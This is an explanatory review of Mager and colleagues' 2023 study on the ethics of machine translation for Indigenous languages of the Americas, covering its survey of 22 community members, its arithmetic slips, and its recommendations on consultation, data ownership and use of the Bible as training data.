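# "Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages": the 2023 study by Manuel Mager and colleagues

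## What does the paper ask, and what did it build on?

Mager, Mager and colleagues (2023) consulted 22 Indigenous language activists, teachers and community leaders for *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages*. Most would welcome machine translation (MT), or translation by software, for their own languages. They also want members of their communities to take part in building it. They disagreed about who should own the data behind such software.

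The paper appeared in July 2023 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading society for natural language processing (NLP), the research field that builds software for handling human language. Mager and colleagues presented it in the main conference at the ACL's Toronto meeting, as a poster in a session on linguistic diversity. The study's participants all came from the Americas, and an appendix repeats the paper in Spanish so that they and their communities could read it. Mager and colleagues produced the Spanish version with Google Translate and corrected it by hand.

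Manuel Mager did the work at the University of Stuttgart and had moved to Amazon's AWS AI Labs by the time of publication. Ngoc Thang Vu was at Stuttgart, Katharina Kann at the University of Colorado Boulder, and Elisabeth Mager at the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México. Three of the four, Manuel Mager, Kann and Vu, work on machine translation and co-wrote a technical introduction to it, *Neural Machine Translation for the Indigenous Languages of the Americas* (Mager, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2023). The authors state in a footnote that Manuel Mager belongs to the community of Zoquipan, in the Mexican state of Nayarit, which is presumably part of what they mean when they describe the study as done "with indigenous leadership".

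Mager and colleagues asked three questions. How do community members want to be involved in machine translation (MT), and why? Are there topics on which nobody should collect data, train a model or translate without the community's explicit permission? How can researchers collect data ethically? Knowing where an MT system needs people and where it can do without them helps explain why these questions matter.

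### Where people enter a translation system

A neural MT system learns from parallel data: sentences in one language matched with their translations in another. Write $X_i$ for a Spanish sentence and $Y_i$ for its translation into Wixarika, an Indigenous language of Mexico. The system contains a large set of adjustable numbers, $\theta$, which together assign a probability to every candidate translation of a given sentence. Training adjusts $\theta$ so that the translations people actually wrote become as probable as possible, which means maximising

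$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \sum_i \log p(Y_i \mid X_i; \theta).$$

The trained system builds its translation of a new sentence from left to right, one word or part of a word at a time. It picks each one based on the source sentence and the translation so far.

A network trained on few sentence pairs can fit them closely and still fail on new sentences. Mager, Bhatnagar and colleagues put the usual training set for an Indigenous language of the Americas at 4,000 to 20,000 sentences as of 2023. The Wixarika–Spanish collection has 8,966. Inuktitut, spoken in Arctic Canada, is a rare exception, with about 1.45 million sentences from legislative text.

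Bilingual speakers often produce those pairs by translating a list of foreign sentences, which is quick but pulls the result towards the topics and even the grammar of the source language. Recording and annotating ordinary speech avoids this but costs much more. Speakers also evaluate the output, judging whether it is fluent and keeps the meaning. The last stage is a public service that anybody may use.

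Researchers can also evaluate translations without speakers, and often replace human judges with an automatic score that compares the output with a reference translation. These scores are crude. For example, the Wixarika for "I have two brothers" includes the word *nep+we'iwa*, which contains the element *p+*, and this element has no Spanish equivalent. If a system leaves it out, BLEU, the most widely used score, gives no credit for the word, while chrF, which compares characters, gives credit for the rest.

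Mager and colleagues observe that speakers take no direct part in training a translation system. If sentence pairs already exist, in an archive or a printed Bible, and a team evaluates its system with an automatic score, it can build and publish the system without ever speaking to anyone who uses the language. Much of the ethical argument is about teams that work this way.

### Low-resource is not the same as endangered

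NLP researchers call a language low-resource when it has too little data for a given computing task. The term describes the data. Javanese, with some 95 million speakers, counts as low-resource, while French, with about 64 million native speakers, is among the most studied languages in the world. An endangered language, by contrast, is at risk of losing its speakers. Mager and colleagues list six categories from UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation:

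- *safe*: all generations speak the language;
- *vulnerable*: people use it only in a certain domain, such as the family;
- *definitely endangered*: no children speak it;
- *severely endangered*: only elderly people speak it;
- *critically endangered*: the remaining speakers know it only in part and seldom use it;
- *extinct*: nobody can speak it any more.

Most Indigenous languages are endangered to some degree, though Mager and colleagues describe Wixarika and Quechua as spoken across all generations. Among the causes of endangerment, they name conquest, economic pressure, state language policy, discrimination and standardisation. Standardisation is an awkward issue for machine translation, because a system trained on a few thousand sentences does better when everybody spells words the same way.

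In *Not always about you*, Liu, Hatcher and colleagues (2022) had already shown what is lost when NLP papers use one label for both conditions. They imagine three communities, Elephant, Ocelot and Coyote, all with "low-resource" languages. Elephant has around ten million native speakers. Within a year it collects 60 hours of speech, has online workers transcribe it, and trains a speech recogniser with an error rate below 20%. Coyote has a handful of fluent speakers, most of them elders who need rest between sessions. It takes more than five years to gather 16 hours of speech, only six of them purely in the language, and its recogniser gets just under 40% of words wrong. That may still be good enough to produce rough transcripts for learners to correct, which is what Coyote needs. When a company offers to build a learning app in return for the data, Elephant accepts and Ocelot, the mid-sized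 community, wants time to think. Coyote refuses because of what outside researchers and the government did there in the past.

In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, Bird (2020) objects even to the term "acutely under-resourced" because it suggests that Indigenous languages lack something that big languages have and that technologists should supply it. Bird had worked that way for years, collecting data on a large scale. After living in an Aboriginal community in northern Australia, Bird concluded that treating a language as data alienates the people who speak it. One of Bird's examples is a speech scientist who asked a linguist for recordings and translations but did not want the linguist's dictionary or any contact with speakers. Bird argues that outsiders should support what the community has already decided to do.

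Bird is more sceptical of MT than Mager and colleagues are. Many Indigenous communities already use a contact language, the wider language they share with outsiders, for the things language technology usually does, so Bird suggests starting with better tools for local varieties of those languages. Bird also complains that nobody systematically tests whether technology improves a language's chances of survival. Mager and colleagues cite Bird on colonial history and on consultation, but they do not respond to this complaint, and their introduction states that MT can assist revitalisation.

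Neither earlier paper reported what Indigenous speakers thought of MT. Liu and colleagues surveyed 23 language teachers from four endangered-language communities, and most thought each technology listed would be of some help. The list covered writing, splitting words into their meaningful parts, speech recognition, video processing and learning apps, but not MT. Bird consulted Indigenous advisers but said that the paper did not represent their views.

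### What fieldwork codes have in common

Linguists who record endangered languages have debated their conduct for decades. Mager and colleagues draw on the ethical codes of the Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies (AIATSIS), the Linguistic Society of America and DOBES, a programme that documents endangered languages. They find three themes that all three codes share.

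The first is consultation, in which researchers tell the community what they plan, negotiate the aims and terms, and reach an agreement before work starts. The next is respect for the local culture, which means learning the community's history and involving its own researchers, speakers or governing bodies. The last is sharing, which means the community should be able to use the papers, books and data the project produces. Even a promise to share can sound grudging. In its rules, the DOBES archive promises the speakers who contributed open access to "their" data, with the quotation marks in the original.

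To support consultation, Mager and colleagues cite "convention 167" of the International Labour Organization. They mean Convention 169, the Indigenous and Tribal Peoples Convention of 1989, which is listed correctly in their references. The error is harmless, but the treaty supports their argument less than the citation suggests. The tex they quote concerns a right to preserve and develop institutions, languages and cultures, and a treaty binds states, not individual researchers. The claim that researchers must consult therefore has to be justified on moral grounds.

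### Translation as an instrument of rule

Those grounds are partly historical. Colonial powers used translation to govern and convert people. The authors' main twentieth-century example is SIL International, formerly the Summer Institute of Linguistics, which they say translated the Bible in countries with Indigenous cultures as part of an effort to change those cultures. SIL describes itself as a faith-based nonprofit that works with local communities on literacy, education and linguistic research as well as Bible translation.

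Mager and colleagues qualify the charge in a long footnote. They call SIL's role controversial and say that no single statement can sum it up. Many of the communities that received religious texts were already Christian because of earlier colonisation. In communities that were not, the translations had missionary aims and divided people. They give the Wixarika as one example, citing a published article. They also say that Christians using the SIL-translated Bible set off a conflict within the community of Zoquipan. Their only cited source for this is Manuel Mager's membership of that community, so readers can't check the details. They also grant that unethical research can produce material that later helps to revive a language.

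The colonial history of translation is relevant to machine translation (MT) because whoever controls translation decides which texts enter a language, and a small community can end up flooded with foreign material. MT makes that easier. It could also help human translators catch up on work that states have neglected. Mager and colleagues point out that Mexico and Bolivia recognise Indigenous languages as national languages, which in their view obliges both states to translate laws and official documents, and that this has not happened. The colonial record doesn't prove that MT does harm, but it is a good reason to ask who picks the texts, which better translation quality would not resolve.

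In *Primum Non Nocere* (Latin for "above all, do no harm"), Schwartz (2022) had derived duties for researchers from the same history, and Mager and colleagues adopt three of them. Research must benefit the community, which for Schwartz means concrete products that the community has asked for. Researchers must be accountable to the community's governing bodies and report to them regularly, much as they would to a funding agency. They must also do no harm, even if that means not starting the research. Schwartz puts another obligation before these, "cognizance", which requires researchers to learn the history of colonisation, and of researchers' part in it, before working with any data. Mager and colleagues mention this need but do not count it as an obligation.

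Schwartz also went through 9,602 abstracts published between 2013 and November 2021 in the ACL's main conferences and journals. Eleven mentioned an Indigenous language of North America, and none mentioned one from South America.

### Why the authors wrote no code

Schwartz wanted the ACL to adopt a formal ethics policy for research on Indigenous languages. A year later, at the ACL's conference, Mager and colleagues declined to draft one and instead offered questions and "non-normative" recommendations. Part of their reasoning comes from the linguist Arienne Dwyer, who holds that every fieldwork situation needs its own compromise. They fear that a code may bring in rules that are too complicated or do not fit, and push aside the discussion that people need to have. They also object that written norms address individuals, while many Indigenous communities decide such matters collectively, so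 a code would impose an outsider's way of deciding before any discussion took place.

People who work on reviving languages have reached similar conclusions. *Ethical aspects and cultural sensitivity in language revitalization* states that no code of ethics is universally valid, even within a single community. Belew and Holmes (2023) call their document *A Linguist's Code of Conduct*, but fill it with reflections, questions and suggestions that they invite readers to adapt.

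All of this works for a researcher who is already talking to the community. It does little about the team that downloads its sentence pairs and never meets a speaker, because no rule obliges that team to join the discussion. A code has a clear advantage here. The AIATSIS code (2020) covers archives and existing data sets, even when the research doesn't directly involve human participants, and researchers must comply with it to get money from Australia's main public research funders. The institute adds that written standards help Indigenous people trust researchers, since both sides know what to expect. At DOBES, everybody who uses the archive's material has to accept its code of conduct, as Wittenburg (2005) explains in its access policy. Neither arrangement covers a company that trains a model on text from elsewhere, but the ACL could attach conditions to the papers it publishes.

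Without a shared minimum ethical standard, researchers set their own. *MUDIDI* (2026), a paper on digitising dictionaries with language models, calls for prior consent, a share in the benefits and recognition of communities as the owners of their cultural and intellectual property. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) reports that the writers whose works went into its data had consented, and that the researchers followed "some protocols" that Pinhanez and colleagues proposed in 2023. Both groups took the matter seriously, but a writer's consent does not establish that their people consent, and a newcomer who read both papers would not know which consent to get.

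Mager and colleagues themselves followed the AIATSIS and DOBES codes in their study. They also write that informing the community, negotiating and reaching agreement "should happen in all cases", which is a norm even if they call it something else. Their objections count against a long rulebook that fixes the terms in advance, but much less against a short rule that requires researchers to seek agreement before they start and lets each community decide the terms in its own way.

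## Who was asked, and what did they answer?

Mager and colleagues sought participants from twelve peoples: the Aymara, Chatino, Kichwa of Otavalo, Maya, Mazatec, Mixe, Nahua, Otomí, Quechua, Tenek, Tepehuano and Zapotec. On average, there were fewer than two participants per people, and some of the names cover more than one language. For example, the answers mention Popti' and Chol, which are separate Mayan languages.

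Mager and colleagues contacted potential participants online. They wrote to people through project websites and public social media accounts, approached people at least one author already knew, and posted an open call, checking that those who replied belonged to the target group. All 22 participants were volunteers. The authors do not say how many came by each route or how many declined.

The questionnaire had 12 questions and was available in Spanish and English, though only one person completed it in English. Three questions covered the participant's role, fluency and people, and the rest dealt with machine translation, data and research. To protect the participants, the authors did not ask for names, ages or genders. They also give no breakdown of roles or fluency in the text or the appendix, so readers can't tell whether, say, fluent speakers were more worried than learners. No ethics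 board approved the protocol. When asked about this in the ACL checklist attached to the paper, the authors said they followed ethical guidelines.

The authors also spoke one to one with two of the participants, a Mixe activist and a Chatino linguist. They call the whole project an interview study in the abstract, but report little from these conversations beyond confirmation of the survey's main results. In practice, the evidence is a form that 22 people filled in, often with one-line answers.

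Mager and colleagues used MT to translate the Spanish answers into English and then edited the result by hand, but some errors remained. One participant hoped that MT would keep the language going "through time and distance", but the English version has "hold the tongue", because *lengua* means both "tongue" and "language". The English heading above the list of advantages is a question about dangers, so "Easy access" is listed as a danger in the English version. The appendix prints the Spanish originals alongside the English, so these errors are easy to catch.

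### Sharing the language and taking part

Seventeen of the 22 participants (77.3%) said that their community does not restrict sharing the language with outsiders. One wrote that nobody has the right to restrict its spread. The other five presumably chose "yes" or "it depends", the other two options. Mager and colleagues rightly conclude that researchers cannot assume that every community will agree to share its language. But even the 17 answers don't amount to permission, because sharing a language may mean teaching a visitor to hold a conversation, and the question did not mention recordings, data sets or software.

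Participants strongly supported including community members in MT projects. The form listed five choices: any team in the world may build a system; including community members is preferable; only members should do the work; the project needs the express permission of a community body; or nobody should do such research. Only one person chose express permission. The comments in favour of including members were mostly practical. One participant thought that outsiders alone would produce mere approximations, since only members of the culture know how people use the language. Another wanted to prevent researchers from imposing words that do not exist.

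These choices overlap, although AAPOR (2022), the American association of opinion researchers, advises that the answers to a closed question should not overlap. A person can prefer a mixed team and also believe that the team needs permission, so the single vote for permission probably understates how many people want it. In answers to other questions, one participant would make data public only with the community's consent, and another saw no problem with MT "as long as the community is involved".

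### Hopes

Mager and colleagues write that a strong majority considers MT beneficial, citing a chart of the answers to question 5. But in that question, participants rated how dangerous an MT system would be, on a scale from 1 to 5. They were not asked to rate its benefits, and someone who thinks a tool is harmless may also think it is useless. One participant complained that the question was "very ambiguous" because it was unclear whether it meant dangerous for the speakers or for the linguist.

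The answers to the open question about advantages support the claim better. All but one participant named one. The wording encourages positive answers, and some of the answers are lukewarm. One person expected a system to be practical but confusing, and another thought it might help only with vocabulary and short phrases. Still, the 22 answers give little reason to think that these people opposed MT.

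About seven of the answers on what respondents wanted from machine translation concern learning or teaching the language. Several others concern its status or visibility, such as making Kichwa a normal sight in a modern medium. Only three clearly describe translation in the usual sense: talking with people who speak only the Indigenous language, using translators in hospitals and government offices, and translating recorded interviews. Errors do a lot of damage in the most popular use, language learning, because learners can't notice and ignore a bad translation as fluent speakers can.

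That helps explain why participants split over releasing a system that translates poorly. The printed figures are 54.8% in favour and 45.5% against, which add up to more than 100%. Twelve of 22 would be 54.5%, so the split was almost certainly 12–10 and the first figure a misprint. If one supporter had switched sides, the result would have been a tie. One opponent feared that learners "would learn in the wrong way". Supporters mostly expected people to improve the system over time.

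The question also forced an unnecessary choice. Participants could say that nobody should use a poor system or release it to the public, or that it would be good to see the progress and help correct it. The form didn't include the option of giving an early version to a few speakers for correction without releasing it to the public, which might satisfy many people on both sides.

### Fears

Participants expressed most of their worries in answer to another open question. The Spanish version was about any possible "problem", while the English version was about dangers, so some answers describe mere obstacles, such as the lack of a special keyboard. Three participants saw no problem.

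About six answers concern meaning. Participants wrote that some cultural concepts make sense only in the original language, that Quechua depends on context, and that a listener sometimes has to be present to understand Chol. A speaker of O'dam, a Tepehuano language, explained that one long word may express a whole phrase, so words don't match Spanish words one to one. Neural systems don't need such a match, but the concern about context is more serious when a system processes one sentence at a time.

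Four answers concern variants, the local forms of a language. INALI's *Lenguas indígenas nacionales en riesgo de desaparición* gives Mexico's official count as 364 variants in 68 groupings. A team with a few thousand sentence pairs has to choose one variant or mix several, and either choice favours some speakers' usage over others'. One participant feared that this would lead the "experts" to standardise the language, which would be "a tremendous mistake". Another listed "the unification of the language" as an advantage of MT. Both were answering for their own languages, and a researcher who had asked only one of them would have got a confident but incomplete answer.

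Three participants worried about outsiders profiting from the language or controlling its data. One thought people might use the tool because it was practical and not bother to learn the language. This fear conflicts with the hope of those who wanted MT for teaching, and the survey can't show which is right because it collected expectations, not results. Another participant pointed out that not everyone in a community may agree to make its language available to all.

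### Topics to keep out of a system

Participants chose which of nine listed topics, plus "others", would be suitable for MT. Everyday talk came first with 15 votes, followed by science and education, culture and traditions, and medicine and health, with 14 each. In a later open-ended question, participants could name topics that nobody should machine-translate. Mager and colleagues report that most respondents named no harmful topic and that religion was the second most common answer.

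A recount of the 22 answers in the appendix gives a different order. About nine name religion or the sacred, seven (not a majority) name no harmful topic, and six name something else, such as laws, swear words or "cultural meanings". The order depends on what counts as religion, however. Only six of the nine clearly concern sacred or ceremonial material, such as a healer's songs. One names "Western religion", and two mention religion without specifying whose. If these three are counted separately, "no topic" comes first, by seven answers to six.

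The distinction matters because the harms are different. People who want to protect ceremonies worry about what is taken out of the community, while someone who objects to Western religion presumably worries about what is brought into it. Mager and colleagues later question the use of the Bible as training data, and only one answer is clearly relevant to that.

Fourteen participants welcomed medicine as a topic, but two others listed medicine and health as harmful, and another listed cures. The majority view settles little here, because medicine includes both a clinic's phrasebook and a healer's knowledge of plants, and a community could easily want to translate one and keep the other private.

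Some of these fears would remain however good the software became. One participant explained that the words of ritual speeches and songs have great force when spoken, so nobody should say them out of context. An accurate translation would do as much harm as a bad one, perhaps more. Mager and colleagues also report that some communities rely on the language barrier to keep the decisions and strategies of their assemblies private, a barrier that only a good MT system would remove. They present this as a worry of their participants, but none of the answers in the appendix mentions assemblies. It may come from the comments or the two interviews, which they quote only in part, so readers can't tell how many people share it.

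### Who should own the data

In question 11, Mager and colleagues asked what should happen to the sentence pairs that a translation system needs. They report that 29.4% of participants thought a community should own them, 20.6% chose the speakers who took part, and 17% chose the research group, a figure they found surprisingly high. They also report a strong feeling that data should be public, but give no figure for it in the text.

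These percentages can't be shares of 22 people. Six of 22 is 27.3% and seven is 31.8%, so no whole number of participants gives 29.4%. Both of the more precise figures fit if the total is 34:

$$\frac{10}{34} = 29.4\%, \qquad \frac{7}{34} = 20.6\%.$$

No smaller total fits both. The authors probably let participants tick several boxes and divided by the number of ticks, but they do not say so. The table below is therefore an inference, based on reading 17% as six ticks (17.6%, rounded down) and assigning the remaining 11 to the public option.

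| The data should | Share given in the text | Ticks, if the total is 34 | Share of the 22 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| be public, without restrictions | not given | 11 | 50% |
| belong to a community body | 29.4% | 10 | 45% |
| belong to the speakers who translated | 20.6% | 7 | 32% |
| belong to the research group | 17% | 6 | 27% |

If this is right, the published percentages understate support for every option, and nearly half of the participants wanted community ownership, rather than under a third. Between four and twelve people would also have chosen more than one option, so some of those who chose the research group may have chosen the community too.

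The question mixed up ownership and access, so ticking several boxes would have been a sensible response. A community can own a collection and let everybody use it. But the form listed "public" as an alternative to three kinds of owner, which made public access look incompatible with ownership. Some of the disagreement about ownership may therefore come from how the form posed the question.

The comments still differ. One participant was wary of academic institutions because the community has trouble getting access to recordings that academics and libraries hold. Open data would help with that complaint. The person who filled in the English form had the opposite worry. Only one person used that form, so their answers to all three open questions can be read together. They called MT great for interview recordings, said it would be helpful "as long as the community owns the language corpus",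 distrusted both academic and commercial handling of that corpus, and would keep out anything ceremonial. If the survey reported only a percentage in favour of MT, this person would count as a supporter and their three conditions would be lost.

According to INAH's *En conferencia, debaten los retos de las lenguas indígenas* (2026), Manuel Mager was still asking in a lecture that September who has the right to use language data.

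### How far the answers reach

Even if Mager and colleagues had drawn their participants at random, 22 would be too few for precise percentages. At a 95% confidence level, 17 out of 22 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 57% to 90%, and the 12–10 split with anything from 35% to 73%. Those ranges assume a random sample, but Mager and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and personal contacts. AAPOR warns that the biases of opt-in online polls remain a concern even when pollsters attach a statistical interval to the results.

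The bias probably favours machine translation. People who run online language projects, or who know somebody who builds translation software, are likely to be more comfortable with technology than others in their communities. People who want nothing to do with outside researchers had little reason to fill in the form, although their views matter a great deal to questions about permission.

Online recruitment also misses people who are not online. In INEGI's *Encuesta Nacional sobre Disponibilidad y Uso de Tecnologías de la Información* (2026), Mexico's official survey of internet use, 88.9% of people in urban areas and 75.2% in rural areas used the internet in 2025. The lowest rates were in Oaxaca and Chiapas, two southern states where many people speak Indigenous languages. Age makes a bigger difference, with only 30.3% of Mexicans aged 75 or over online. These figures cover the whole population,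 and the urban-rural gap was wider in earlier years. Elders are often the most fluent speakers of an endangered language and know its ceremonies best, so Mager and colleagues' survey may well have missed the people with the most to say about sacred speech.

Mager and colleagues call their work a case study. They say that the participants' views are their own and not those of their nations or communities, and warn against applying the results outside the Americas, where peoples have had other histories and other dealings with fieldworkers. They don't claim to have measured Indigenous opinion, which is a good answer to most complaints about the sample. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* explains that qualitative researchers look for themes rather than estimate figures for a population, and stop when more participants add no new themes.

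By that standard, 22 people is a respectable number but may not be enough. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes one study in which 12 interviews exhausted the themes within a fairly uniform group, and another that needed 20 to 40 to find themes shared across different cultures. Both used interviews, which draw out more than a line typed into a form. The survey is good evidence that people hold the fears it records, but it is less reliable as a complete list.

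The authors do not always follow their own caution. They write in their discussion that, "as we see in this study, many communities do not require this permission". Their evidence is that 17 individuals reported no restriction on sharing their language. Some of these individuals may belong to the same people, and none had to say whether a research team would need to ask first.

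## What does the paper recommend, and do the recommendations hold up?

Mager and colleagues recommend that researchers consult the community before they build anything, involve its members in the work and give them credit. Asking first is sensible because the survey did not settle whether a research team needs permission. Involving speakers has practical as well as moral value, since they catch errors that an automatic score misses. Mager and colleagues also want community members who are named as co-authors to have a real share in decisions about data and technology.

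### Whom to ask

Some communities require a permit from their governing body. Others have no central authority, which Mager and colleagues admit can make it hard to work out whose permission counts.

A team from IBM Research and the University of São Paulo ran into a version of this problem. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team began contacting Indigenous groups in Brazil in 2022. After a series of meetings, the Tenondé Porã community on the outskirts of São Paulo invited the team in 2023 to work with high-school students. In weekly two-hour workshops, the students tried writing tools for their language, Guarani Mbya, and discussed how to improve them. The team tests prototypes only with the community's express authorisation, and does not release its data or models even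 to other AI researchers.

This is proper consultation, but only about 1,500 people live on the land the school serves, while Guarani Mbya has some 6,000 speakers in Brazil. Tenondé Porã can decide what happens in its own school, but it is much less clear whether it can agree to a translator on behalf of the language's other speakers.

Mager and colleagues see promise in what they call "KP labels", a misprint for the Traditional Knowledge (TK) labels of the nonprofit Local Contexts, to which their link leads. Anderson, Hudson and colleagues (2026) explain how the labels work in *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data*. There are 30, counting a companion set for biological material. Each states where material comes from, the community's rules for sharing it, or which uses the community permits. Each has a fixed icon and title, such as "TK Non-Commercial" or "TK Community Use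 Only", and a description that the community rewrites to suit itself. The community then sends its labels to whoever holds the material, for inclusion in the catalogue record. Archives and researchers cannot issue labels, but they can attach a notice to inform users that Indigenous people have rights in the material and to keep a place for the label.

The labels help with material that already exists, but a researcher can't tell from them who has the final say. Creative Commons reports that at the guidance's launch, Jane Anderson of Local Contexts explained that several communities can put different labels on the same item, and that labels have no legal force. Finding two conflicting labels is useful because it shows a researcher that people disagree, but the researcher still has to talk to them. The label is also stored in the record, so anyone who copies the sentences into a training file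 without the record loses the label.

Some people object to sharing their language with outsiders at all. Mager and colleagues mention the controversy over the Hopi Dictionary, discussed in Kenneth Hill's 2002 chapter on publishing it, as an example of a community's general concerns about outsiders having its language. Leaving out sacred songs or improving the translations would not meet that objection. Mager and colleagues advise researchers to approach such cases through the community's own governance and norms instead of Western law. That advice only means something if a refusal ends the project, and they do not say explicitly that it should.

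### Who owns the sentences

On ownership, Mager and colleagues ask researchers to agree on rights before work starts, keep the data and results accessible to the community, and draw up a separate financial agreement for any commercial use. The timing matters because without an early agreement, rights are determined by law, usually to the community's disadvantage.

Copyright requires an original work with an author. A recording of a song can meet this requirement even if the song itself, handed down by a people for generations, does not. Anderson and colleagues give the example of Jesse Walter Fewkes, an amateur anthropologist who recorded Passamaquoddy songs on wax cylinders in Maine in March 1890. Fewkes and later Harvard University held the rights to the recordings, which the Passamaquoddy never owned. Those rights have since expired, so anyone may now legally use the recordings without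 asking. In 2015 the Library of Congress began working with the tribe to remedy this as far as it could. It returned digital copies and let the tribe decide what information, if any, to share in return.

The same can happen with modern translation data. In *Modeling the Sacred*, Hutchinson (2024) describes JW300, a collection of around 100,000 sentences in each of 300 languages that researchers took from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. Masakhane, a grassroots African NLP project, trained translation systems on it until 2023, when lawyers advised that this breached copyright. Masakhane asked for permission, and the Jehovah's Witnesses declined. The publisher could therefore stop African researchers from using text in African languages, but the speakers of those languages had no comparable right.

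Mager and colleagues tell researchers to settle ownership with "annotators or study participants", which is odd because these individuals can sign away their own rights in the sentences they wrote but can't sign on behalf of their people.

Some survey participants suggested Creative Commons licences, the standard permissions with which copyright holders let the public reuse their work. Mager and colleagues doubt that these are the best option because they were not designed for Indigenous needs, but the paper does not elaborate. Only a copyright holder can grant such a licence, so a community that does not hold the copyright to a text cannot grant one. The licences can require users to credit the source, share adaptations on the same terms, make no commercial use or make no adaptations, but none of these conditions reserves a text for the community itself.

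Creative Commons and Local Contexts published guidance together in September 2026 to try to close that gap, with a Spanish edition titled *Guía para la gestión de información y colecciones de origen indígena*. They advise museums, libraries and archives to use licences and labels together, in the same field of the record. Where a licence lets everybody use an item and a label restricts it to the community, they recommend dialogue. That may work between a museum and a tribe, but a company in a hurry can point to the licence and ignore the label, because only the licence is binding.

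The same document has better advice for anyone making new data, which is to transfer copyright to the community wherever possible and include the community in choosing a licence. This gives the community legal standing from the start and allows the advice to "agree beforehand" to be written into a contract. Pinhanez and colleagues also point to the Kaitiakitanga licence, which members of the Māori language community wrote for their own data.

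Keeping data accessible to the community is the least controversial request. Mager and colleagues are responding to documentation projects that withhold recordings even from the people who speak on them. A team can give speakers access without making the data public. The financial agreement depends on that restriction, because a company has little reason to negotiate for sentences that anyone can already use online.

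### Technology as tequio

Participants wanted community members to help build these systems, so Mager and colleagues recommend training Indigenous researchers and engineers, and they ask the field to value that work more highly. They connect this with a proposal by Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, a Mixe linguist from Oaxaca, to treat technology as *tequio*.

*Tequio* is collective, reciprocal work for the common good. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) describes how Aguilar Gil derives from it the idea of *tequiología*, an approach to technology based on reciprocity rather than patents. One of her examples is the *milpa*, a traditional farming system, which is a technology that nobody pays a licence fee to plant. An essay from the AI Now Institute translates her term as "technologies as collaborative work for mutual support". People often reply to her that capitalism gave us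 our technology, an argument she calls the "iPhone fallacy".

Applied to machine translation, *tequio* would presumably mean that speakers write the sentences as shared labour and own the resulting system together. A common good in this sense is not open to everyone, because someone who takes the result without contributing is outside the exchange. Current methods make full common ownership difficult. A few thousand sentences can't train a good translator from scratch, so teams adapt a large existing model, generally one that a big company built. The community may own its sentences and the adapted copy, but not the original model.

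Training Indigenous engineers doesn't solve this, since their employers may well own the code they write. In a September 2026 report quoted by AIthropology Lab, Marco Martínez, an activist from the same people as Aguilar Gil, argued that putting a language into an AI system is pointless "if the code does not belong to us".

Aguilar Gil's position is also more demanding than the paper suggests. Mager and colleagues present *tequio* as a way of working together on technology. In a column in *El País* in October 2026, Aguilar Gil asked whether putting Indigenous languages into AI means that "we repurpose our languages to serve as vehicles for the capitalist system", and she has said that communities must decide whether they need AI at all. Some are starting with that question. In May 2026, the network Rising Voices brought together fifteen digital activists who speak Tsotsil, Tseltal or Ch'ol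 in San Cristóbal de las Casas to consider whether they wanted to engage with AI and, if so, how.

### Why the Bible is everywhere

Mager and colleagues make their firmest recommendation about the Bible, which they say should be used as training data only with care and after consultation. They advise teams that have no close relationship with each community, as in an experiment with hundreds of languages, to avoid it. They are cautious because Bible translation was used in colonization. They also report that some participants worried about the influence of Western religions, although more of the answers about religion concerned a community's own ceremonies.

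Researchers who follow the recommendation give up a great deal. Hutchinson notes that the Bible exists in over 2,000 languages, is translated with great care, is often free to use, and has numbered verses that line up across languages without further work. On 10 August 2023 Hutchinson searched the ACL's archive of papers for "bible" ten times and, because the search engine's counts vary, got between 1,920 and 3,890 results, compared with 291 to 547 for "Quran". Not every paper that mentions the Bible trains on it, so Hutchinson read through the first 100 results for "bible" and kept 88 as relevant. Of these, 23% were about machine translation and 48% concerned at least one Indigenous language.

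A team that never chooses the Bible may still end up with it in its data. Hutchinson cites an audit of an early version of MADLAD-400, a data set built from a general web crawl. The audit found significant amounts of Bible text in the data for 141 of the 498 languages. To avoid the Bible, a team therefore has to filter it out language by language, which requires someone who can recognise it.

Few papers discuss any of this. *ParCourE* (2021), which presents a tool for exploring a collection of Bible translations, is a partial exception. Its ethics section warns that the Bible contains views on divorce and homosexuality that many people do not share, that its language may be dated, and that nobody knows how the collection's languages were selected. The section does not discuss consulting speakers of those languages.

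### A translator with and without it

In *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*, Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues (2024) measured how much training on the Bible helps machine translation of Guarani Mbya. They retrained an existing German-to-English translator to translate Guarani Mbya into English. One version was trained on 3,155 sentence pairs from a dictionary, school texts and traditional stories, and another on 6,340 pairs from the New Testament. They tested each version on 300 everyday sentences and on 970 verses from the Gospel of Matthew, which they had kept out of training. In the table, higher scores are better.

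| Training data | Everyday sentences (BLEU) | Everyday sentences (chrF) | Bible verses (chrF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Guarani Mbya at all | 1 | 12 | 15 |
| New Testament only | 7 | 20 | 46 |
| New Testaments in 39 languages | 6 | 19 | 39 |
| Dictionary and stories only | 11 | 25 | 21 |
| New Testament first, then dictionary and stories | 15 | 32 | 35 |
| Both together | 15 | 32 | 50 |

A system trained only on the Bible translates everyday language poorly, worse than one trained on half as many ordinary sentences. Adding scripture in 38 more languages did not help, but adding the Bible to the ordinary sentences clearly improved the translations. Even the best system was still weak, turning "is your father at home?" into "your father is?".

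It also let wording from scripture into everyday translations. Domingues and colleagues read all 300 everyday translations from the version trained on both sets and marked 14 (4.7%) as possibly contaminated. Two clearly were, including one in which a hunter who should have killed three tapirs "killed three of the jesus". Others, such as "washed his feet", may not have come from scripture. A word filter would catch the two obvious cases and miss most of the rest.

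The gain may come less from the Bible than from having more text of any kind. Domingues and colleagues also trained on smaller parts of the dictionary set, and going from 1,500 pairs to about 3,000 raised BLEU by 3 points and chrF by 5. If that pace continued, roughly 2,000 more everyday pairs would help as much as the 6,340 verses. This is a crude extrapolation, but it suggests that a few paid speakers could write enough sentences to replace the verses.

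The experiment translated into English, so the stray scripture turned up in English. It did not test translation into Guarani Mbya, which could put missionary wording into the language itself. That is closer to what people who object to the Bible fear.

Domingues and colleagues let the people who speak the language decide whether to use the translator, but they advise keeping the contaminated version away from the general public. If a community needs a translator urgently, they would restrict it to members who understand the risk and monitor what it produces.

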